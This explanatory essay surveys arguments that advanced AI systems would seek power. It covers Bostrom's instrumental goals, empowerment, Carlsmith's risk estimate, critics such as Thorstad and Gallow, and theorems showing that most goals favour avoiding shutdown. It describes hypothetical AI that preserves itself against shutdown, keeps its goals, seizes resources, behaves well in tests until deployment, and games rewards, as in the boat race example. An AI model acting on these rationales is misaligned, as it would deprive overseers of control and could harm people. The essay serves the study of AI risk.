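*AI prediction case study 5* uses humans as a test. If almost any intelligent agent would have these drives, humans should have them too, yet humans are not expected utility maximisers. Financial traders may come closest, but only at work. The human case is good evidence against the claim that intelligence alone produces the drives, but weaker evidence about machines that can rewrite their own software, since humans can't do that. Omohundro saw some of the same tendency in people, and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion.

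### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) builds on Omohundro's idea but drops the word "drive", because the word suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but we wouldn't usually say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom lists five goals and discusses when the reason to pursue each one weakens.

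| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When the reason is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Copies with the same goal could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | An agent will do more for its present goals if it still has them later | Adopting a new goal would make others trust it |
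| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or thinking costs too much |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants | The technology is expensive, or could help rebels |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal, given good enough technology | Collecting them is expensive, or rivals already hold them |

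Bostrom says the goal of acquiring resources could be unlimited even for an agent that wants very little. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check its count. Say it values success at 1, there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. If each check lowers the total value by 0.0001, it stops after two. So a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest resource use, but even a tiny penalty for each check can be enough to limit it.

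Bostrom repeated the thesis in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Gallow, he uses it there as a reason to expect that building a superintelligent machine would end in existential catastrophe by default.

### How near the two lists come to power

Tarsney observes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 one. Both writers come close to it, though. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that systems will be motivated to take other people's resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He also thinks they will hurry to claim new resources, partly to keep others from using them.

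Bostrom comes closer still when he discusses cognitive enhancement. He says the first superintelligent agent might gain a "decisive advantage" that would let it shape the future according to its preferences. An agent without serious rivals, which he calls a singleton, could determine global policy on its own. In his conclusion, he mentions agents that turn their intelligence into extreme power and influence, and he adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

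In these passages, an agent might gain or use control over people while pursuing an entry on the list, but such control is never an entry itself. Resources have a different role here than in Hobbes, for whom riches were power because they won friends and servants. Bostrom recognizes that people often accumulate wealth for status and influence, but thinks a machine with no society around it would still want matter and energy to build things. Most of his list is about power over nature, and people appear in it as obstacles or raw material.

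Tarsney thinks that many of the listed goals, and perhaps all of them, are forms of power-seeking, but he doesn't try to prove this. He formalizes the claim that power is itself a convergent instrumental goal. Carlsmith made power the central entry on the list.

### Empowerment

A measure that could unite the lists already existed. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted that animals strive for dominance, people and states strive for money and power, and good players of the board game Othello try to have as many moves available as possible. They thought each of these put an agent in a position to do many different things if it wanted to. Their rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do is to keep its options open.

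They call their measure empowerment. It comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to work out how much a sender can get through a noisy line to a receiver. In empowerment, the agent is both. It sends by acting and receives by observing what happens. The formula is

E = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over p(a).

A is the agent's next n actions, treated as one long action, and S is what the agent observes after the last of them. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the actions are known and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and two tosses have 2.

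The mutual information also depends on p(a), the probability that the agent takes each sequence of actions. If the agent always takes the same sequence, the mutual information is zero. The channel capacity is the maximum mutual information over all possible p(a). It describes what the agent could do, whether or not the agent behaves that way.

For example, suppose an agent has one button that turns a lamp on and another that turns it off. If the buttons always work, its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. If each button does the opposite one time in ten, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If the lamp ignores the buttons and flickers at random, the agent still sees two different outcomes, but empowerment is 0 because an outcome adds to empowerment only to the extent that the agent can bring it about.

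### An agent in a room

When each action has only one possible result, H(S|A) is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach, because the agent does best by making them all equally likely.

An agent in an empty room of 10 by 10 cells can see which cell it is in, and at each step it can stay in place or move north, south, east or west. In the middle of the room, one step can lead to five cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent in place, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. To get this maximum, the agent has to end up in each of the three cells a third of the time. If it chose the five actions equally often, it would stay in the corner three times out of five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits.

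Over two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells from the middle and 6 from the corner, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits in the middle and 2.58 bits in the corner. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even though it is not trying to reach any particular cell.

This gradient disappears if the agent looks far enough ahead. Within 18 steps it can get from any of the room's 100 cells to any other, so empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. An agent that can do everything from anywhere gets no guidance from the measure, a problem that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" in their review, *Empowerment*.

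Klyubin and colleagues also put a box in an open grid. Over five steps, an agent far from the box can reach 61 cells, an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the box can't move, it blocks the agent's way and slightly lowers empowerment nearby. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't change empowerment.

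The last result is deliberate. *Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who knows that a patient can make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, the patient will never know about this control. The measure counts only effects that the agent itself can detect, so it is narrower than power in the ordinary sense. A factory owner has power over a river downstream even if the owner never sees the pollution.

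A dead agent's empowerment is zero because all actions have the same effect for it. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has reason to avoid dying, even though nobody has told it to.

### Whether the outcomes matter

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about the outcomes. An agent might have to choose between a room with eight lamps it can switch on and off and a room with a single lever that either releases a medicine or doesn't. The lamps can form 256 patterns, so the first room scores 8 bits, while the second scores 1. An agent that seeks empowerment would choose the lamps even if somebody's life depended on the medicine. More generally, Salge and colleagues state that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a desired state unless that state is highly empowered.

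When the result of every action is certain, empowerment ranks situations by counting options, just as Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranked menus. It therefore has some of the same odd consequences, such as ranking ten cars that differ only in colour above a train and a car. But empowerment's count depends on the agent's senses, so the ten cars are one option to an agent that can't see colour and notices only how it travels.

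So whoever designs the sensors decides which differences count. Evolution has done this for animals, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest that empowerment helps to explain how. On their account, creatures that live in complete darkness would lose their eyes, because their eyes can't detect the effects of their actions. But a creature that could produce a flash of light would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. They acknowledge that the work so far, mostly on simulated worlds like the grid, is not conclusive.

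### What changes when a list becomes one number

A list of drives is easier to use than empowerment. Without calculating anything, a supervisor can look for attempts by an AI system to copy itself or prevent a shutdown. Calculating empowerment directly requires knowing the probable result of every sequence of actions, and with five actions available at each step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps. Each entry in a list can also have its own argument and exceptions, as in Bostrom's list.

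But it is hard to tell when a list is complete, or whether two of its entries are really one. An earlier paper by Omohundro (2007) lists four drives, including creativity. The 2008 paper lists six, and the 2013 post lists four again, without creativity. Neither his lists nor Bostrom's include a separate entry for friends or reputation, which were important to Hobbes. A single quantity covers such cases without anyone having to think of them first. A friend adds to an agent's empowerment if the friend's help lets the agent bring about something it otherwise couldn't, and a box the agent can push adds to it in the same way. The quantity also explains why survival and money belong on the same list, and makes it possible to compare a gain in one with a loss in the other.

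Empowerment doesn't directly measure two of the drives on Bostrom's list, improving one's reasoning and keeping the same goals. It takes the maximum over every sequence of actions, including those the agent would never think of, so better reasoning doesn't raise it unless it also makes new actions possible. Changing the agent's goals doesn't affect it either. Omohundro's robot would resist being made to play checkers in addition to chess, because it would then play less chess, but its empowerment would be the same before and after the change. Yet Bostrom considers keeping the same goals even more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can copy itself.

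We could include this entry after all by defining power as the ability to achieve the agent's current goals. An observer who doesn't know those goals would then have to make assumptions about them before measuring the agent's power.

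## Power-seeking becomes the central premise of the argument about AI risk

Omohundro and Bostrom each listed things that almost any advanced AI system would have reason to want, and neither list included control over people. Around 2018, researchers who worried about AI began to make such control central to their argument. They reasoned that a system with the wrong goals would seek power to achieve them, and that an error in training could in this way become a disaster for everyone. Philosophers have since disputed the inference that a system would seek power because power is useful.

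### From influence to power

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a wide variety of goals could lead an AI system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a "narrower target". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, explains why this matters for training. Developers keep the systems that behave well in tests. If good behaviour leads to deployment, and deployment gives a system more access to the world, a system with almost any goal has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Good test results may therefore reveal little about the system's goals.

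The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the case for self-preservation in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Richard Ngo made a similar comparison, the "second species argument", in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020).

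Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will have a lot of control over how they build AI. He therefore bases his argument on the incentives of AI systems. Compared with some earlier writers, he gives less weight to sudden leaps in ability, to AI that repeatedly improves itself and to a single system that dominates the world.

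Some writers, including Ngo in 2019, suggested that the arguments for an AI catastrophe had changed over the years. Carlsmith thinks the basic argument stayed the same, and Bostrom's remarks about agents that turn intelligence into extreme power support this view. But Carlsmith's report made the role of power explicit and divided the argument into premises that a critic could reject one at a time.

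### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Strategically aware systems have a model good enough to predict what would happen if they gained or lost power. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the board.

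Each premise below assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Premise: by 2070 | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove much of this behaviour, and tests may reveal the rest |
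| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may lead people to act in time |
| This will permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | People may still contain the systems |
| That will be an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | The systems might create a good future |

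The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises, which all concern power-seeking, multiply to about 10%, while those of the other three multiply to about 49%. Most of his doubt is therefore about whether systems will seek power in unintended ways, and how far this will go. Someone who treats the first two premises as certain would get 9.9% from the other four.

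Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the exact figure. High and low estimates for the premises give anything from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he has been thinking about. Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the result, since people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Multiplying the six probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that happen without all six premises being true, for example because someone builds such systems out of curiosity.

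### Why misaligned behaviour needs power to threaten everyone

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues objectives that its designers did not intend. This happens easily and often does limited harm. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the engineers can see the fault and correct it. The danger is much greater if the system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to take it off the grid.

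Carlsmith compares ordinary technical failures to a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or evade the people containing it. A system that never seeks power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. The power-seeking premise therefore separates the misaligned behaviour that could threaten everyone from the much larger amount that could not.

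The hypothesis linking the two kinds of behaviour is that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. Carlsmith's reason is that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition". He adds that one way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has, as in the example of the two doors, and suggests that "options-seeking" might even be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". That term would sound less like greed, but it would also hide the control over people that makes the fifth premise alarming.

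The hypothesis assumes less about an agent than Omohundro's list did. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent maximisers of expected utility, and critics could reply that real agents are nothing like that. Carlsmith assumes only that an agent plans roughly as a person does when travelling from New York to San Francisco. Its objectives don't have to be simple, fixed or fully spelled out. This generality makes his predictions less certain. He worries that loose versions of "planning" and "strategic awareness" may not justify the conclusion that a system will seek power whenever power would help it.

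The concept of power also covers actions that nobody thought to list. When OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, it rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp, so the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. A list of things that hiders need would probably have left out the ramp, which is of no direct use to them, but controlling it takes an option away from the seekers.

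This is weak evidence about advanced AI because the world was small, it is unclear how much the agents planned, and the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour. But it illustrates why Carlsmith expects power-seeking to take many forms outside a game, such as making backup copies, impersonating people and increasing people's reliance on the system. A system could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling valuable goods and services.

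### Two meanings of "incentive"

If power is useful almost by definition, we can't infer from its usefulness what any system will do. Carlsmith recognises this and treats the claim that systems will seek power as an empirical claim that could be false. Gallow thinks many people move from one claim to the other when they say that a superintelligent agent "will be incentivised" to gain something. They may mean that the agent would be better off with it, or that it would be rational for the agent to try to get it.

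Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which somebody who makes the ambitious claim retreats to the modest one when challenged and returns to the ambitious one later. The billionaire example shows the difference between the two claims, because Gallow would be better off with the money but has good reason not to pursue it. Another example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Extra resources and better technology might be useful in general, but stopping to acquire them would delay the milk.

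Carlsmith had already answered a similar objection, that most humans don't seem very interested in power. He agrees that most people have no good reason to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but says most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks people don't seek more power because they have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, they live under laws, and many ways of gaining power would violate moral rules they care about.

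The two examples are compatible. A person should seek a billion dollars if the gain, weighted by the chance of success, outweighs the downsides, which is true of the cheque and usually false of the company. So the dispute is partly about how large the downsides of seeking power would be for an advanced AI system. Some of Gallow's opponents think they would be very small. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply about effort, delay and scruples, but a weaker one about the chance of success, which also depends on ability.

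Carlsmith accepts that short-term objectives give a system less reason to seek power, since a task like delivering milk ends too soon for seeking power to be worthwhile. He considers such objectives a promising safety measure. But he expects people to want AI systems that can run factories and companies, and that work involves objectives that extend over years.

### Robbing a bank to get the money

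A cheque lying across the street is also an easy case because collecting it hurts nobody. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, the money would be just as useful and the robber would get away with it. Thorstad would still refuse to rob the bank, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad names three claims that people tend to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power are useful for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's remark about definitions supports only Goal Realization, but his argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

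The usual explanation for why an AI system would disempower humanity is that it will be misaligned and won't care enough about the people it harms. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. For the argument to work, the system must either care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care about something else so much that a feasible amount of it could outweigh that harm.

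The second possibility is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a system values each unit of some product at 1 and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1 million. If taking control would let it make 2 million more units, it gains by taking control despite that loss. If extra units were worth less and less, so that their total value never exceeded 100,000, no amount of production would outweigh the loss. Whether a flaw is catastrophic therefore depends on how the system trades one thing against another, which we can't tell just from knowing that it is misaligned.

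### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Developers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want, and some AI systems have learned the wrong objective as a result. Carlsmith cites a system that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to circle the same blocks instead of finishing. A system may learn the wrong objective even when success is measured perfectly. If every exit in its training mazes has a green arrow beside it, it may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Russell imagines a more frightening case, in which people ask an AI system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs sooner.

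Thorstad thinks these examples don't support the fear of extreme misalignment. Many involve very simple systems, and Russell's requires a superintelligence with a primitive understanding of its instructions. Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean and consider wrong. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting people and gave moral reasons. He also expects systems to misapply their goals less often as their abilities grow and their training covers more situations.

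Carlsmith's report offers an answer to this. He says the problem is getting systems to pursue what we want for its own sake, not getting them to understand what we want. Agents trained to collect bananas in a world full of people may come to understand human wishes very well, and act on them whenever people pay them in bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

GPT-4o's answer is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what a model would do over weeks of work with money, tools and a difficult target. Thorstad grants that a system with a plan to disempower humanity would have reason to hide it. But his main point is about the burden of proof. He only has to show that the usual examples don't make extreme misalignment likely, not that it is impossible, and he is convincing on this. Carlsmith's own estimate of 40% for the third premise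 is consistent with that conclusion.

Carlsmith has other doubts about his argument. The grid system might plan carefully to favour town A but never consider plans that involve seeking power. Training would strongly discourage any power-seeking that developers could see, and perhaps thoughts of it as well. He considers this possible but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking a fact that it was well placed to notice. A colleague, Ben Garfinkel, compared this to how people rarely consider murder, perhaps because of their upbringing. Carlsmith answers that murder would seldom serve their aims anyway, and that people consider it more often when it would. He also worries that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already concerned about it, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

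### When would seeking power be rational?

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith admits that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous". A system whose motivations partly favour power will seek it only if the system also plans coherently, considers a plan for gaining power, and cares about outcomes far enough ahead to have time to acquire the power and use it. Seeking power must also be its best option once it has taken everything into account.

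He breaks this last condition into four factors, illustrating them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to live in hiding afterwards. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

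Suppose the employee values her present life at 10, failure at 2, and a rich life in hiding at 12, which is 16 minus 4 for the lying and stealing. With a 50% chance of success, the theft has an expected value of 7, so she keeps working. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 80%. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 6, she would steal at a 50% chance. An employer can therefore discourage theft by improving security, treating staff well or hiring honest people. Carlsmith thinks AI safety should likewise combine control over what systems want with control over what they can do, much as societies teach children that crime is wrong and also make it difficult.

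The framework also explains why older arguments seemed so strong. Many of them assumed a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route to which it has no strong objection. In the employee example, only the comparison of 16 with 10 would remain. The system would then need only a mild preference for being in charge to find seeking power rational. Without such an advantage, all four factors matter again, and Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that systems will find it rational to seek power.

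A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's 2024 version of the argument, argues that a takeover can be easy "without being rational". The commenter points out that the rest of the world has not violently disempowered them, even though their values differ from almost everyone else's. This is a fair warning against assuming that a difference in values leads to conquest, but the rest of the world would gain very little by disempowering one person, while a system that took over the world might gain a great deal.

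### The dispute in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues against inferring from high-level incentives that AI will inevitably seek power, partly because today's models are psychologically complex and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still takes the dangers of AI seriously, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes the essay as a warning about imminent risks.

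Defenders of the older argument reply that a system with no tendency to gain power in any form would be too weak for the work people want it to do. They add that even if someone built a strong system without that tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one that had it. This reply doesn't depend on the character of any particular model, but it assumes that lacking that tendency makes a system much less capable. It also blurs the difference between acquiring enough resources for a large project and disempowering humanity, which is the difference between Thorstad's second and third claims.

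In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues for abandoning the concept because its definition may be too vague to have predicted anything. This criticism is fair when people count anything useful as power. It is weaker against Carlsmith's later conditions, because a system could clearly fail to meet one of them, for instance by having no objectives that extend beyond the next ten minutes.

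These writers all ask whether it would make sense for an AI system to seek power. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a system may do so even when it makes no sense. Taylor thinks models can learn to seek power for its own sake, either through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, or by adopting the character of someone who seeks power. Their abilities are also uneven, so a model may be excellent at hacking, where it can quickly check whether an attempt has worked, but poor at judging whether a particular hack would help a larger plan. It could then successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan that has no realistic chance of working.

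If Taylor is right, Gallow's billionaire is less reassuring, because an agent that misjudges its chances, or simply likes having power, may try anyway. In the theft example, an employee who wrongly believed she had a 90% chance of success would go ahead, and could wreck the payment system before anyone caught her. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than rational power-seeking, because it doesn't require a system that could win. The danger is smaller in one respect, since a hopeless plan won't give an AI system lasting control of the world, however much damage it does. Taylor proposes putting more effort into restricting what models can do, which would protect people whether or not the model had a sensible plan.

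## Proofs that most goals favour keeping options open

Carlsmith thought the usefulness of power followed almost from its definition. Other researchers wanted a proof, so they described agents and their surroundings mathematically and worked out what the agents would do under many different goals.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examined the hope that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state, adds up these values, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that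 region equally.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that pays back whatever resources it needs and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. The paper proves three results:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with its best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region.
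2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Extra resources never reduce the actions available to an agent, so after taking a region's resources, it can still carry out any plan that was possible without touching the region.

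The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and the agent can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 0, 1, 1 and prefer it that way. The only other region has three 0s, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. An agent that gives the people's region no weight burns all three of their bits and uses the energy to turn the three 0s in the other region into 1s, for a total of 3. If it left the people's region alone, it would have to burn one of the 0s in the other region to change another, for a total of only 1.

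Now suppose that each 1 in the people's region is worth 2 to the agent. The agent then uses up one of its own bits to change their 0 into a 1. In both cases, the people lose the pattern they liked.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a powerful AI to ignore humans must argue that the resources in Earth's biosphere aren't worth the effort of taking them. Pointing to larger supplies in space isn't enough, because the agent could take both. In their model the agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would. They admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

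Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that no theorem was needed to show that agents who care nothing for humanity will treat it badly, and gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning because one cares little about them. The interesting case is an agent that does care about humanity. What it does depends on the weight it gives to the human region, which its designers presumably choose. If they made that weight large, the agent would move resources into the human region.

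This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but the example with the bits shows that a large weight may not be enough. The agent that valued the people's region most spent resources on it and still gave them something they didn't want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to happen in general because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad considers that claim important but says their theorems don't support it at all.

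### Goals as rewards on a map

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that an agent's goals divide neatly by region and that resources help it pursue them. Turner and colleagues drop these assumptions and use a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next state after each action. "Markov" means that how the agent reached its current state doesn't affect these probabilities.

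A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects that number at every step it spends in the state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy maximises the discounted total, and V*(s) is that maximum for an agent starting in state s.

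Averaging V*(s) over many possible goals would give a rough measure of how well an agent can pursue goals in general from s. But V*(s) includes R(s), the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer affect. It also usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct both problems in their definition:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. The later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total future reward into an average reward per step.

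For example, suppose every state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If the agent can never leave a state whose reward is 0.8, and γ is 0.9, then V* for that state is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Subtracting the first 0.8 leaves 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again. The POWER of such a state is therefore its average reward, 1/2.

If the agent can move from a state in one step to any of n such places and stay there, it goes to the best one, so the state's POWER is n/(n + 1). This gives 2/3 for two places, as in the corridor with two doors, and 3/4 for three. The definition of POWER extends Arrow's way of ranking menus from a single choice to a sequence of choices.

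POWER can also depend on how patient the agent is. Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can eat candy forever or wait one step and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend forever. An agent that cares only about the next step is choosing between candy and waiting, so its POWER is 2/3, and waiting is its best choice for half of all goals. A very patient agent is in effect choosing among the three final outcomes, so its POWER is 3/4, and waiting is its best choice for two thirds of goals.

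Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment, which measures what an agent can make itself observe after a fixed number of steps. For example, one traveller might choose between two package tours, each with its own lunch and hotel, while another chooses lunch and hotel separately. Both can end the day in either of two hotels, so each has 1 bit of empowerment over the whole day. The second traveller has more POWER, because they can have the better lunch and the better hotel even when neither package includes both.

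The definition assumes that the agent knows the best policy for any goal. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one of the available policies is to buy the winning ticket. An appendix to the paper therefore suggests a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about, so learning increases an agent's power. Suppose a map has five places to end up, two of which are almost impossible to find. With random rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 on average, one that can find the three easy places scores 3/4, and one that knows the whole map scores 5/6.

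### Counting goals by rearranging them

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If we knew that an agent wanted only to be switched off, the switched-off state would have a POWER of 1, and any state from which the agent could no longer be switched off would have a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on picking the right set of goals, so they count rearrangements.

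Take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. A comparison between two states holds for "most" goals if, whichever reward function we start with, at least as many of its rearrangements support the comparison as go against it. The paper proves two such results for every discount factor:

- **More options give more POWER.** Suppose everything the agent can do from one state has a matching copy among the things it can do from another. Then the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most goals.
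- **Moving towards more options tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the map that the agent can't reach any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. Then the action leading to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal for most goals.

The proof of the second result swaps rewards between states. Suppose the right-hand part of a map contains a copy of the left-hand part, and the agent has a goal for which going left is strictly better. If the rewards of matching states are swapped, the agent can now get everything on the right that it could previously get on the left, and perhaps more. On the left, it can now get only some of what it could previously get on the right. Going right is therefore strictly better under the new goal. The swap turns every goal that favours left into one that favours right, and no two goals turn into the same one,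 because repeating the swap restores the original. So the goals that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

### The left room, the right room and shutdown

The paper applies these results to a small map. From its starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't reverse its choice. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can settle in either inner state. In the left room, it can settle in only one, and if it visits the other it has to come straight back.

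With random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and each inner state of the right room has a POWER of 2/3. The state where the agent can settle in the left room falls between them, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. Because the right room contains a copy of the left room, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left for most goals, however patient the agent is.

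Shutdown needs a different argument from entering a room, where an agent has to pass through the entrance before it can settle. Turner and colleagues use a result about agents with γ = 1, which care only about their average reward in the long run. When such an agent has several places where it could settle, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. It may still pass through that place, as a robot may cross the centre of a room even if few goals would make it stand there for ever. But an agent can't pass through shutdown on the way to somewhere else, so if it tends not to end up there, it also tends not to go there. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other places to settle. Most goals therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

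Optimal agents do not necessarily tend to seek POWER. The paper gives a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of goals. A traveller could face the same choice between going straight to a junction that leads to two towns and going first to a port, where they can settle or continue to the junction. The port has more POWER because the traveller can still settle in any of the three places from there. But a patient traveller who prefers one of the towns gains nothing by stopping at the port, so going there first is best only for the third of travellers who like the port most.

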